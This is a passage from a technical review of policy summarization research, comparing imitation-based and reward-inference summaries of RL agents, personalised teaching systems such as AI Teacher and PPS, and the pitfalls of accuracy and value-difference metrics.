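For each world, the researchers made summaries with both methods and gave every summary to both simulated observers. They repeated each combination 75 times from random starting points and averaged the results. They tried summaries of 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 states and chose the shortest length beyond which the best settings for each method stayed the same. In the gridworld, they applied this rule only to the IRL method, because the imitation observer kept improving with every increase in length.

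When each observer had a summary made for it, the imitation observer predicted more actions correctly in Pac-Man and HIV treatment, and the reward-inferring observer predicted more in the gridworld. Measured by value difference, the ranking was the same in HIV treatment and the gridworld, but the two observers were about equal in Pac-Man.

Lage and colleagues think the ranking depends on how well each observer can represent the agent's policy. In the gridworld, five colour weights describe the reward exactly, so an observer who infers the reward can in principle recover the whole policy. An imitation observer can't recover all of it, because they compare only nearby colours.

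The HIV result is harder to explain. Clustering the patients for the reward-inferring observer lost little information, since the most common action in each cluster was right more than 95% of the time. The agent's reward may not be a weighted sum of the six measurements, or the observer's model of how patients respond may have been too crude.

### The cost of a mismatch

With few exceptions, each observer did best with a summary made for it, often by a wide margin. The table gives exact figures for the summaries that the researchers later showed to people. These figures cover all the states outside each summary. The HIV summaries in the table have only 12 states.

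| Summary | HIV: imitation observer | HIV: reward-inferring observer | Gridworld: imitation observer | Gridworld: reward-inferring observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 89% | 44% | 63% | 20% |
| IRL | 76% | 91% | 24% | 91% |

The gridworld has five possible actions (four moves and stopping), so an observer guessing at random would be right 20% of the time. A mismatched summary of 24 cells therefore gave an observer almost no advantage over guessing.

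In the HIV world, the wrong summary lowered the imitation observer's result by 13 percentage points and the reward-inferring observer's by 47. On these figures, a designer who didn't know which type of observer would see the summary should choose the IRL summary, because its worse result is 76%, compared with 44% for the imitation summary.

The way each method picks examples probably explains much of the loss. The close decisions in an IRL summary may be poor guides to what the agent usually does, and the separate states in an imitation summary don't show where the agent's routes lead.

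The study's design partly explains the advantage of matching, because the imitation method minimises the same errors that the researchers then counted, and they tuned both methods on matched pairs. Matching was therefore expected to do better, so the useful results are how much worse mismatched pairs did and in which cases they did no worse.

The benefit of matching the summary to the observer disappeared in two cases. In Pac-Man, the reward-inferring observer did about as well with the imitation summary as with its own, on both measures. The reward there had only three features, so almost any reasonable set of examples may have been enough. In the HIV world, the imitation observer predicted many actions wrongly when given an IRL summary made of four-step trajectories. The value difference was still low, so most of those mistakes must have made little difference to the simulated patients.

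### Summaries that suit both observers

In *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, a shorter paper from the same year, Lage and colleagues looked for summaries that still work when the designer is wrong about the observer. They used the same three worlds, measured only accuracy, and averaged the results over 20 restarts. The summaries had 48 states in the gridworld and 24 in the other two.

Matched summaries again gave each observer its highest accuracy. In the gridworld, no summary worked well for both observers, even though the summaries now showed more than half of the 81 cells. Mismatches mattered less in the other two worlds. In Pac-Man, the imitation observer did better with IRL summaries made of two-step trajectories than with longer ones. In the HIV world, it did better with trajectories of two or three steps than with trajectories of four.

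This is probably because shorter trajectories let a summary cover more separate situations. A summary of 24 states can hold twelve two-step trajectories but only six four-step ones, and an observer who copies similar cases benefits from having more to choose from.

The choice of imitation summary also mattered. In the HIV world, the reward-inferring observer did better when the algorithm treated a wider range of patients as similar (a length scale of 10 instead of 1).

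In practice, a designer could make several summaries for the more likely observer and test them on a simulation of the other. If two summaries work about equally well for the first observer, the designer can show the one that also works better for the second. This takes only computing time, but it wouldn't have helped in the gridworld, where the designer has to know how the observer reasons.

### The test with people

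Lage and colleagues recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw a single imitation or IRL summary from either the HIV world or the gridworld. The researchers left out Pac-Man because many people already know the game. They also disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the blood measurements.

The gridworld groups saw the whole coloured map, with arrows showing the agent's actions in 24 cells. The HIV groups saw 12 bar charts, each showing one patient state with the treatment written above. After a quiz on the instructions and three practice predictions, people predicted the agent's action in nine new states while the summary stayed on the screen. They received $1.50 and up to $1 more for accuracy. At the end, they described how they had made their predictions.

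The next table compares their results with those of the simulated observers on the same nine states.

| | HIV: imitation summary | HIV: IRL summary | Gridworld: imitation summary | Gridworld: IRL summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated imitation observer | 67% | 33% | 78% | 11% |
| Simulated reward-inferring observer | 33% | 78% | 22% | 100% |
| People | 45% | 33% | 38% | 37% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 20% | 20% |

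In the HIV world, people did significantly better with the imitation summary, getting about one more answer right out of nine (p < 0.001). Lage and colleagues classed 78% of people's descriptions of how they answered as imitation, such as choosing the treatment given to the patient with the most similar chart, and only one description as reward inference. With the IRL summary, people got three of the nine answers right, when guessing would give about two.

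In the gridworld, the summary made no significant difference. (The paper gives a two-tailed p-value of 0.24 for 36 and 37 people, although 39 people saw the IRL summary. The figure fits a one-tailed test on all 39, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.5. The conclusion is the same either way.)

### How much the HIV result shows

The HIV result is the main evidence that matching helps people, not only simulated observers. It agrees with the simulations, and the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. However, several features of the study make it hard to say how much of that difference came from matching.

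The nine test states exaggerate the contrast. Lage and colleagues picked them so that matched observers would do well and mismatched ones badly, as in the simulations. They also balanced the actions and left out gridworld cells where two actions were equally good. The wrong summary lowers the simulated imitation observer's score by 13 points across all unseen HIV states, but by 33 points on these nine. Choosing states this way was a reasonable way to test whether an effect exists, but the results are a poor guide to its usual size. If people's 12-point difference shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 5 points over all states.

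The summaries also differed in layout. The imitation summary showed 12 separate patient states, while the IRL summary showed four trajectories of three states each. Consecutive states of one patient probably look alike, so people who saw the IRL summary may have had fewer distinct cases to compare. A third group shown 12 separate states picked at random would have helped to test this. If that group had also scored 45%, the advantage would have come from seeing separate cases rather than from the algorithm that chose them.

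Each group also saw only one summary. The statistical test accounts for differences between people, but another imitation summary of the same agent might have been better or worse. Repeating the study with ten summaries of each type would give a much better idea of how well the two methods work in general.

Even with the matching summary, people did much worse than the simulated imitation observer (45% against 67%), perhaps partly because they judged similarity differently. The simulated observer compared all six measurements as numbers. Some participants compared the heights of the bars, some their order, and some the overall shape of the chart. One looked for charts that formed a curve. A summary can therefore be based on the right general strategy but the wrong assumption about how the observer judges similarity.

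### Why the gridworld showed no difference

Two summaries can tie on average even when they have opposite effects on different people. Suppose slightly more than half of the gridworld participants copied, the rest inferred rewards, and everyone reasoned as well as the simulated observers. Participants would then average about 52% with either summary, even though each person would do far better with one than with the other.

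The participants' descriptions make this explanation unlikely. The 20 people who described inferring rewards scored 66% on average, and their scores did not differ between the two summaries. The simulated observer that infers rewards scores 22% with one summary and 100% with the other. A difference that large should have shown up even among 20 people.

These people seem to have solved the problem more simply than the simulated observer did. Sixteen of the 20 mentioned blue squares, usually as the place the agent was trying to reach. Several of those who had seen the imitation summary noticed that the agent stopped there. Someone who sees the whole map and believes that only blue matters can predict most moves by tracing the shortest path to a blue square. Without that assumption, the simulated observer had to estimate a reward for each of the five colours, and it had little evidence for this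 if it saw only separate moves.

In *Toward Robust Summarization of Agent Policies*, the slides for a talk on the study, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues ask whether reward inference should include "sparsity assumptions", meaning that the observer expects few features to matter. The participants' answers suggest that it should. An algorithm with this assumption might also choose different examples, since one clear view of the agent stopping on blue would be more useful than several close trade-offs between minor colours.

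People who described copying scored 27%. The overall averages imply that people whose descriptions were too vague to classify also scored about 27%. The 20 who described inferring rewards did well, but almost everyone else did little better than guessing. In this world, how people reasoned mattered much more than which summary they saw.

People who paid more attention may have been more likely both to spot the goal and to answer correctly, so we can't conclude that reward inference caused the higher scores. Someone who looked for a goal and didn't find one may also have relied on nearby arrows instead, and then described doing that.

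### Can people report how they reason?

Much of the case for matching depends on these descriptions, because they are the only evidence of which strategy each person used. One researcher sorted them and another checked the result. This is weaker than having two people sort them independently, and the paper gives no measure of agreement.

The gridworld answers were especially hard to sort. About 58% counted as neither copying nor reward inference, but some of these closely resemble answers in the other groups. For example, one person who used the nearest tile as a guide counted as copying, while another who looked at what the agent did in the surrounding squares did not. The paper compares 11 people who copied with the 20 who inferred rewards, yet its appendix lists 14 answers under copying.

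The appendix also shows which summary each person saw, and this points to a problem for the idea of matching. In the gridworld, 10 people described copying and 8 described reward inference after seeing the imitation summary. After the IRL summary, the numbers were 4 and 12. In the HIV world, about 85% of those who saw separate states described copying, compared with about 64% of those who saw trajectories. (The appendix lists 39 and 33 answers for these two groups, although the paper reports 37 and 35 people, so a few labels may be wrong.)

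The numbers are small and the sorting is rough, but the pattern makes sense. It is natural to look for similar cases when shown separate states, and to ask where the agent is going when shown a path across a map. If the summary influences how people reason, a designer can't simply find out which kind of observer someone is and then choose the examples, because the examples may partly determine which kind of observer that person is.

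Where reward inference leads to better predictions, as it seems to in gridworlds, designers might encourage people to use it by showing whole routes. The study didn't test this directly, and the IRL summary didn't raise the average score.

### Later evidence on how people reason

No one appears to have repeated the comparison as of late 2026. Later studies with people have mostly addressed other questions. For example, Qian, Huang and Unhelkar compared personalised summaries with generic ones in *PPS*. The studies in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and the 2025 method in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* both assume that people infer rewards.

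Narayan provides better evidence from people's own explanations. Participants gave 363 explanations during the lessons, while their reasoning was still fresh. Two people sorted the explanations and agreed on 78% of the 72 that both had read. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Fifteen participants mainly inferred rewards, two mainly copied, four mostly restated the task, three mostly said how confident or confused they were, and one fitted no category. Narayan concludes that the results support the usual assumption about how people learn a robot's policy, and for gridworlds they do. But every participant saw examples designed for reward inference, and both games took place on small maps with visible goals, so the study can't show what people would do with an imitation summary or a less familiar task.

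In *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies* (2025), Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman studied how people learn from others without using self-reports, by analysing the choices of 226 people in a fishing game. Each of three boats mostly catches one type of fish and sometimes another. Only one type is valuable at any time, and which type that is changes every six or seven rounds. Players know what each boat tends to catch but not which fish is valuable. They learn this by watching a mentor who always knows and picks the better of the two boats available.

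Each block of the game began with a sequence that separates copying from goal inference:

1. The mentor chooses between a boat with a 20% chance of catching the valuable fish and one with no chance, and takes the first.
2. The mentor chooses between a boat with an 80% chance and one with no chance, and takes the first.
3. The mentor faces the same choice as in step 1 and takes the 20% boat again.
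4. The player chooses between the 20% boat and the 80% boat.

A player who copies the mentor takes the 20% boat, which the mentor has used more often and more recently, while a player who has inferred which fish the mentor wants takes the 80% boat. Players took the 80% boat, as goal inference predicts, in 62% of these choices.

Levy and colleagues then fitted several models to all the choices in the game. The best-fitting model combined goal inference, with a weight of about 0.64, and a simple kind of copying that repeats the mentor's last choice if it is available. This fits Huang's evidence from the driving study that people combine inference and copying. It also suggests that sorting people into two types, as Lage and colleagues did, may be too simple, because one person can use both strategies within a few minutes.

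The percentages may not apply to policy summaries, because the players were choosing for themselves. The game also made goals easy to infer, since players could see exactly what each boat tended to catch.

Levy and colleagues expected people to infer goals more often when more money was at stake, because inference takes more effort. But making the valuable fish worth ten times as much had no detectable effect. They suggest that inference may have been too easy in this game for the effort to matter. If the result holds for harder tasks, designers can't assume that users will reason more carefully about an agent just because its decisions are important.

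An earlier account, which Levy and colleagues discuss, holds that people copy when they can't find a reliable explanation in terms of goals. This would explain the difference between the two worlds in the study by Lage and colleagues. In the gridworld, people saw the whole map and the places where the agent stopped, but in the HIV world they saw unlabelled bars and couldn't tell which ones the treatment should raise or lower. One participant complained of not knowing whether each bar was good or bad.

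Lage and colleagues suggest that people tended to copy in the HIV world because it was unfamiliar. The disguised labels made it even less familiar, so the 78% may be weak evidence of how a doctor would read the same summary. A doctor who knew what each measurement meant could consider what the agent was trying to achieve, and might then learn more from the IRL summary. Repeating the HIV study with real labels, and with both doctors and laypeople, would show whether the strategy depends on the task itself or on what the observer knows about it.

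## Adapting the summary to one person

People who reason in the same way may still need different examples because they start with different ideas about the agent. Most methods show everyone the same summary, but a few research groups have tried to estimate what a particular person believes and choose examples that correct those beliefs.

### A belief about candidate policies

One way to represent a person's expectations is to list several policies the agent might have and give each a probability. An example then changes these probabilities by Bayes' rule, much as it did for the candidate rewards in the driving study:

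new belief in policy e ∝ π_e(a | s) × old belief in policy e

Here π_e(a | s) is the probability that policy e would take the demonstrated action a in state s.

Take the version of the six-cell agent whose grey penalty is only 2, so that it goes left from the top right cell. Suppose a person considers three candidate policies, which differ in just two cells:

| Candidate | Top right | Bottom middle |
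|---|---|---|
| Detour (grey penalty 4) | down | left |
| Direct (grey penalty 2), the true policy | left | left |
| Grey-seeking (grey penalty ½) | left | up |

The person allows for slips by expecting each policy to make the move in the table 85% of the time and each of the other three moves 5% of the time. They think the detour policy is 60% likely and the other two 20% each. Then they see the agent go left from the top right cell. Multiplying the probability of that move under each policy by the policy's prior probability gives 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 for the detour policy and 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 for each of the others. Dividing by the total, 0.37, gives updated probabilities of 8% for the detour policy and 46% for each of the others.

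If they had seen the agent go left from the bottom middle cell instead, their belief in the true policy would have risen only from 20% to 25%, because they mostly expected that move anyway. For someone who starts with 60% on the grey-seeking policy, the numbers are reversed, with 46% after the bottom middle cell and 25% after the top right. If there is time for only one example, the best choice therefore depends on what the viewer already believes.

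### AI Teacher

In AI Teacher, Qian and Unhelkar's 2022 system, the candidates come from the robot's own reward. The program rearranges the reward's weights among the features and computes the best policy for each version. This gave 24 to 32 candidates for each of three robots. Qian and Unhelkar also considered surveying users or asking them to operate the robot as they expect it to behave, but survey answers are hard to turn into policies, and learning a policy from demonstrations can take a lot of data.

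AI Teacher scores a belief by the share of states in which the person can expect to be right. In the grid, each wrong candidate matches the true policy in four of the five cells, so the person who favours the detour starts at 84%. Showing the top right cell raises this to 89%, and adding the second example raises it to 96%. The second example adds more than the first, and a program that evaluates only the next example would not account for this when it compares possible summaries.

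To look further ahead, AI Teacher treats teaching itself as a Markov decision process. The state is the person's belief, an action is the next example, and the reward is the expected score. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many sequences of examples, focusing on the promising ones, and returns the best example to show next.

The program assumes what the user believes at the start, such as that all candidates are equally likely, and never checks this against the real person. Users personalise the summary themselves by setting up any situation on the screen and asking what the robot would do there. The system also gives short quizzes without answers, and users can check their predictions by setting up the same situation.

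Qian and Unhelkar tested this with 24 people and three simulated robots, which carried out rescue tasks, drove to a door and sorted recycling. Each person learned one robot's behaviour from examples chosen by an algorithm, one from examples they requested, and one from a mixture, with up to 25 state-action pairs per robot. People then predicted the robot's action in 20 situations and averaged 75% accuracy across the tasks.

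With the recycling robot, people scored 90% with the mixture and 68% with the algorithm's examples alone. The mixture also had the higher average with the other two robots. But the teaching method had no significant effect on people's predictions (p = 0.17), and only eight people used each method with each robot. The algorithm-only condition also used Huang and colleagues' method from the driving study instead of AI Teacher's tree search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

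People who chose all their own examples did about as well as those who had the mixture. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that users may be better than the program at identifying what they don't know. If so, a simulator that answers users' questions could provide much of the benefit of personalising without a model of the user. However, people may not think to ask about a situation that would surprise them.

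The number of possible states was a poor predictor of how hard people found a task. The recycling robot has about 80,000 states, but many people found it intuitive. The door-finding robot has only 400, and several people found it the hardest to learn, perhaps because it sometimes drives backwards.

### One round of Personalized Policy Summarization

Personalized Policy Summarization (PPS), which Qian and colleagues presented in 2024, estimates the user's belief by asking questions. It also starts with equal probabilities for all candidates, but each round begins with one or more quizzes in which the user predicts the robot's action in several states.

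PPS assumes that the user picks one candidate policy, with a probability equal to their belief in it, and answers the whole quiz from that policy. It chooses each question to leave as little entropy, or uncertainty, as possible about which candidate the user picked. With three equally likely candidates in the grid, the entropy is 1.58 bits. A question about the bottom left cell would not reduce it, because all three policies go up there. If we ignore slips, a question about the top right cell leaves an average of 0.67 bits, because it separates the detour policy from the other two. A question about the bottom middle cell reduces entropy by the same amount, and the two questions together identify the candidate.

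After the quiz, PPS finds the candidate that best explains the answers and adjusts its estimate:

new estimate = ⅔ × old estimate + ⅓ × (1 for the best-fitting candidate, 0 for the others)

This rule simplifies the published one, which uses a Dirichlet distribution (a probability distribution over possible beliefs), and uses the setting that Qian and colleagues chose. If the user answers "down" for the top right cell and "left" for the bottom middle, the quiz result indicates the detour policy. Its estimated probability rises from 33% to 56%, and the other two fall to 22% each. Two more quizzes with the same result would raise it to 80%. If a user's answers keep switching between policies, the estimate will keep moving however many quizzes they take, because the latest quiz always counts for a third.

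PPS then picks the example that would most increase the user's belief in the true policy. It allows for the chance that the user misunderstands:

expected belief = p_c × (belief after Bayes' rule) + (1 − p_c) × (old belief)

The probability of comprehension, p_c, starts at 0.5. After each quiz, it becomes the share of all questions so far that the user has answered correctly. The user in the grid got one of two right, so p_c stays at 0.5. Seeing the top right cell would raise their expected belief in the direct policy from 22% to 34%, while seeing the bottom middle cell would raise it only to 25%. The program shows the top right cell, updates its estimate, and repeats the process until it has shown a set number of examples. The next round starts with another quiz. PPS considers one example at a time instead of using tree search, so that users don't have to wait.

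The measure of comprehension is crude. If someone answers wrongly because they began with the wrong idea about the robot, it classes them as misunderstanding examples, even though they may understand the next one well.

### How well the estimates work

Qian and colleagues first tested PPS on simulated users, in a navigation task with 32 candidate policies and a rescue task with 24. Some users put 70% of their belief in one policy, and others put 35% in each of two. PPS estimated these beliefs reasonably well after about three quizzes of four questions each. When the robot's policy changed, a simulated user learned the new one faster with PPS than with a version that asked no questions. However, these users updated their beliefs by the same rule that PPS assumes, and real people may not.

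Estimating real people's beliefs was much harder. In an online study, 33 people read a description of what the robot was trying to do, then took three quizzes. In the rescue task, PPS identified the policy in the description for 12 people and a very similar one for another 7. In the navigation task, it identified the right policy for only 2 people and the most similar one for 12. Those two policies differed in only about 14 of the 400 states, so they were easy to confuse.

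PPS may not have caused all of these misses. On average, people's own answers matched the description on only 6 of the 12 navigation questions and 9 of the 12 rescue questions. Some people had probably not taken in the text, in which case the policy that PPS failed to find was not what they believed.

The main trial involved 30 students, half of whom received personalised examples. In each task, everyone first saw six examples of one policy and answered 12 questions. The researchers then told the students that a software update might have changed the robot. The students saw three examples of the new policy, answered six questions and saw three more examples. Both groups took quizzes, but the program used the answers to choose examples only for the personalised group.

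At the end, participants had to put the robot's goals in order of priority. The average scores on these questions were:

| | Same method for everyone | Personalised examples |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 71% | 86% |
| Rescue | 77% | 88% |

Qian and colleagues call this improvement significant but give no p-value, and each group had only 15 people. The personalised group also scored higher on questions about the robot's next action, but the paper reports a significant gain only on questions about goals. That is slightly odd, since PPS selects examples to teach the robot's policy, not its goals. Perhaps the candidates differed mainly in their goals, so an example that ruled out a wrong candidate also ruled out a wrong set of goals.

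### Tests and remedial examples

The closed-loop system that Lee and colleagues published in 2024 estimates the learner's belief about the reward, not the policy. Their earlier methods turned each demonstration into a half-space constraint and assumed that the learner had absorbed it. A wrong test answer can contradict that assumption. Suppose the demonstrations have shown that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps, but the learner then sends the robot through mud to save two steps. This suggests that they think the mud penalty is smaller, and no set of weights lies strictly inside both half-spaces.

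A *particle filter* avoids this problem. It represents the learner's belief with many sets of weights, called particles, each with its own probability. After a demonstration or a wrong answer, particles on the consistent side of the constraint count as equally good explanations. On the other side, a particle's probability falls exponentially with its distance from the boundary but never reaches zero. If a few particles end up with most of the probability, the program draws a new set around them. If new evidence conflicts strongly with the whole set, the program starts again.

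The system teaches in short lessons, such as one on the cost of mud:

1. It shows demonstrations that contradict what the learner probably expects.
2. It tests the learner on a new map that looks different from the demonstrations.
3. After a wrong answer, it shows the correct route, followed by a simpler demonstration aimed at that mistake.
4. It tests the learner again. If they are still wrong, it continues with tests and corrections until they get one right.

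Lee and colleagues compared this full loop with two simpler versions. One showed only demonstrations, chosen in advance by their 2022 method. The other added tests and corrections, but no extra demonstrations or repeat tests. They recruited 206 people and analysed results from 68 in each group. Everyone learned the delivery game and a harder game in which the robot could pick up a skateboard. In every group, the median number of demonstrations and tests was 11 for the delivery game and 22 for the skateboard game.

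The measure was regret, the difference in return between the best route and the route the person predicted. It averaged 0.42 with demonstrations only, 0.29 with tests and corrections, and 0.24 with the full loop. The reduction in regret from demonstrations only to the full loop was significant (p = 0.027) and came mainly from the skateboard game, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others, but on average it achieved about 70% of the improvement without any demonstrations chosen for the individual. Much of the benefit may therefore come from taking tests and seeing the right answers. Tests with feedback are far easier to build than a model of each learner's beliefs.

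People in the full loop did not notice the improvement and rated their understanding no higher than the others rated theirs. In the skateboard game, people who received tests and corrections without further demonstrations found the system less usable than those who only watched. Several said they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

### When the right candidate is missing

AI Teacher and PPS both depend on a fixed list of candidate policies, and Bayes' rule can only move probability between policies on that list. If the true policy is missing, no example can increase the user's belief in it. The designer can easily fix this part of the problem, because they have the agent's policy and can add it to the list.

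It is much harder to ensure that the list includes whatever the user believes. For example, Qian and Unhelkar suggest that a user might expect the rescue robot to do the nearest task first. But the 24 candidates for the rescue task in PPS are the possible fixed orders of four tasks, and none depends on distance. PPS would have to assume that this user believes in one of the fixed orders, and might use its examples to correct a mistake the user hadn't made. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the candidates may not always cover people's assumptions.

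A longer list would help, but computation grows in proportion to its length, and the list can grow very quickly. Four tasks have 24 possible orders, and six have 720. The navigation robot's five doors give 32 combinations, and ten would give 1,024.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* replaces the list with a continuous range of rewards. Moumita Choudhury, Shuwa Miura and Shlomo Zilberstein published it in *ToM4AI 2025*, a collection of workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). The paper's program uses ValueWalk to sample the rewards that an observer would consider plausible after the demonstrations so far. ValueWalk searches over Q-values because calculating a reward from Q-values takes much less computation than calculating Q-values from a reward.

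Like AI Teacher, the method treats the choice of demonstrations as a decision problem. The payoff for showing action a in state s is

P(a | s, true reward) / average of P(a | s, R) over the sampled rewards R

The payoff is high when the action is likely under the true reward but would surprise the observer. For the observer in the grid example who expects the detour, the payoff is 0.85 / 0.37 = 2.3 for the top right cell and 0.85 / 0.69 = 1.2 for the bottom middle. Bayes' rule raised their belief in the true policy by the same factor of 2.3, from 20% to 46%. The true reward doesn't have to be among the samples, because the numerator uses it directly.

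This largely answers the objection for people who think in terms of rewards. It doesn't help with people who copy similar cases, or who think the agent cares about something the designer left out. The method also estimates an observer's belief from what they have seen, without asking them anything, so its estimate is the same for two people who see the same demonstrations. The formula doesn't require the demonstrated action to be one the agent would choose, so a designer who wanted a faithful summary would have to add that rule.

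Choudhury and colleagues report better reward estimates and smaller losses of return in simulation, and illustrate the method on a small grid with three goals. They planned a study with people, but none appears to have followed as of December 2026. Lee and colleagues' particle filter also avoids a fixed list, and it has been tested with people.

### The cost in the user's time

Personalising takes time that users could spend watching more examples. In the PPS trial, each task had 18 questions and 12 examples. Both groups answered the questions, so the trial shows that using the answers helps, but not that the quizzes are worth the time they take. A fairer test would include a third group with no quizzes and more examples. When Qian and colleagues asked 30 people how they would divide their time, 16 wanted to spend three quarters of it on examples and 8 wanted an equal split.

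The closed-loop study gives better evidence on this point, because its groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests. The full loop reduced errors without increasing that number for a typical user, although predicting a route probably takes longer than watching one. People who kept failing tests had longer sessions, by design.

More effort from the learner doesn't always help. Narayan used the particle filter to prepare one course for everyone, then asked some people to explain their predictions in writing and others to both explain their predictions and correct wrong routes. Neither approach significantly improved their predictions, straight after the lessons or a day or so later. The groups had only 12 to 14 people each, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

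In *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans in Integrated Virtual and Physical Training*, Qian and Unhelkar (2024) used AI Teacher to explain a real robot that sorts blocks into bins. One group of participants learned from a simulation alone, and the other could also set up situations for the real robot. They recorded how long participants took.

| | Simulation only | Simulation and real robot |
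|---|---|---|
| Learning time | 3.4 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| Examples seen | 47 | 64 |
| Correct predictions, ordinary situations | 97% | 100% |
| Correct predictions, unexpected situations | 75% | 81% |

The second group spent four times as long and gained six percentage points in unexpected situations, which was not significant (p = 0.20). But some of what they tried was impossible in the simulation. One person put a shoe on the table, and another tested whether the robot would pick up a green packet of chewing gum instead of a green block. No list of candidate policies covered these cases, because the robot's description of its surroundings could not represent a shoe.

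A program could also weigh the user's time directly. In *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023) simulate a teacher who watches a learner in a simple maze and infers the learner's goal and how far they can see. The teacher then picks a demonstration for a harder maze, maximising the learner's expected reward minus a penalty that rises with the demonstration's length. The demonstration teaches where objects are, not an agent's policy, and the learner's true goal and range of vision must again be among the candidates the teacher considers.

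A designer could use the same rule to decide when a policy summary should stop adding examples. In the grid, suppose each example must raise expected accuracy by six percentage points to be worth the user's time. The first example adds only about five, so a program that judged it alone would show nothing. The two together add just over 12, which is enough to justify showing both. The right threshold depends on the user. A longer lesson is more worthwhile for a nurse who will work beside a robot every day than for someone choosing between two vacuum cleaners.

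## How reconstruction is scored and where the score misleads

A rule that stops adding examples when expected accuracy levels off is no more reliable than the accuracy figure it uses. Reconstruction accuracy counts every wrong prediction equally, however harmful the predicted action would be. Value difference measures that harm but ignores wrong predictions that are harmless, so a poor reconstruction can score well on either measure.

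### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Suppose two observers each predict four of the five actions in the six-cell grid correctly. One wrongly expects the agent to go left from the top right cell. An agent that did that would lose one extra unit from that start and nothing extra from the others. The other observer wrongly expects the agent to go left into the wall from the bottom left cell, which would keep it there forever. Every route except the one from the top middle passes through that cell, so the agent would never reach the exit from four of the five starts.

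| | Wrong at top right | Wrong at bottom left |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all five cells equal | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy, cells weighted by the agent's visits | 91% | 64% |
| Value difference, runs of at most 10 steps | 0.2 | 6 |
| Value difference, runs of at most 100 steps | 0.2 | 78 |

Value difference distinguishes the two observers, but the worse observer's value depends almost entirely on when the simulation stops. Lage and colleagues ran each policy for ten steps from every state in the gridworld and Pac-Man, and for five episodes of 200 steps in the HIV world. They rescaled the results to a 0 to 1 scale because the raw values were hard to interpret. Value difference also depends on the starting states, and would be zero for both observers if every run began in the top middle cell.

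Policies with similar error scores can perform very differently, even outside toy examples. In Brown and Niekum's test on random grids, two versions of the volume method led the observer to choose wrong actions at nearly the same rate, 19.6% and 18.6%, but the average loss of return was 1.08 for one and 0.56 for the other. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) describes two driving models with similar average prediction errors. One crashed in every trial, and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed had made a large but brief steering error in one turn, which hardly changed its average error.

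*AirPlayground* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that learned to fly drones by imitating an automatic pilot. The program whose predictions were closest to the pilot's flights, with an average error of 0.54 cm, reached its goal in 21% of its own flights. Two others, with errors of 1.67 cm and 7.11 cm, succeeded in 41% and 39%. Small errors can add up and take a drone into situations that the pilot never met and the prediction test doesn't cover. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) found that errors in the whole resulting path tracked driving success better than errors in single actions did. This is a reason to ask people for an agent's whole route, as Lee and colleagues did, rather than just its next move.

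### Low accuracy with little loss

Accuracy can also be low when the value difference is zero. Suppose an open grid has ten rows and ten columns, all white, with the exit in the top left corner. The agent goes left until it reaches the edge and then up, but an observer expects it to go up first and then left. The observer is right only along the top row and the left-hand column, in 18 of the 99 cells other than the exit, so their accuracy is 18%. The value difference is zero because both routes are equally long from every cell.

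The imitation observer's many, mostly harmless mistakes in the HIV simulation by Lage and colleagues are a milder case.

Whether such errors matter depends on what the prediction is for. Someone deciding whether to buy the robot can ignore them, but someone walking through the same room needs to know which way it will come, so 18% is the more useful figure for them. Value difference describes what would happen if the agent acted on the observer's predictions. Since the agent isn't meant to do that, the score is only a rough measure of how serious the misunderstanding is. It can also hide errors when the agent itself makes mistakes, because a reconstruction may do better than the agent from some starts and worse from others, and these differences can cancel out.

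Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, had a similar problem when they trained small decision trees to imitate a neural network. They constructed a world where counting errors ranks the worse of two policies higher. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the best policy in only a tiny share of the states it visits but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees in a much larger share and earns almost the full reward.

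Their remedy was to weight each state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values, the measure of importance that HIGHLIGHTS uses. In the six-cell grid, the observer who is wrong at the top right now scores 92%, and the one who is wrong at the bottom left scores 83%. The order is correct, but the difference still seems too small. A Q-value gap measures the return lost by making a mistake once, while the observer who is wrong at the bottom left expects the agent to hit the wall on every visit. Bastani and colleagues proved that the exact loss of return is the sum of the losses from each wrong action over all the states that the *reconstructed* policy would visit. That policy would return to the bottom left cell forever, losing one step on each visit.

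### Which states count

When states are weighted by how often the agent visits them, accuracy estimates how often an observer will correctly predict the agent's actions during normal operation. Weighting all states equally counts situations the agent may never meet as much as common ones. But visit weighting has a serious drawback for safety. A self-driving car spends very little of its time in emergencies, so an observer could mispredict what it does in all of them and still score 99%.

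Published figures don't always use the same weighting, even within one paper. Lage and colleagues calculated accuracy over every unseen state in the gridworld and Pac-Man, but in the HIV world they used only the unseen states that came up in five simulated episodes. The HIV accuracies therefore aren't directly comparable with the other two.

Scoring also needs a rule for ties, where two or more actions are equally good. Brown and Niekum count an action as wrong only if it is worse than the best one available, which raises the observer's score in the ten-by-ten grid from 18% to 100%. Leaving tied cells out of the test also gives 100%, but on only 18 cells. If the agent chose at random between left and up wherever they were equally good, no observer could expect to predict more than 59% of its moves, so a score of 55% would be excellent.

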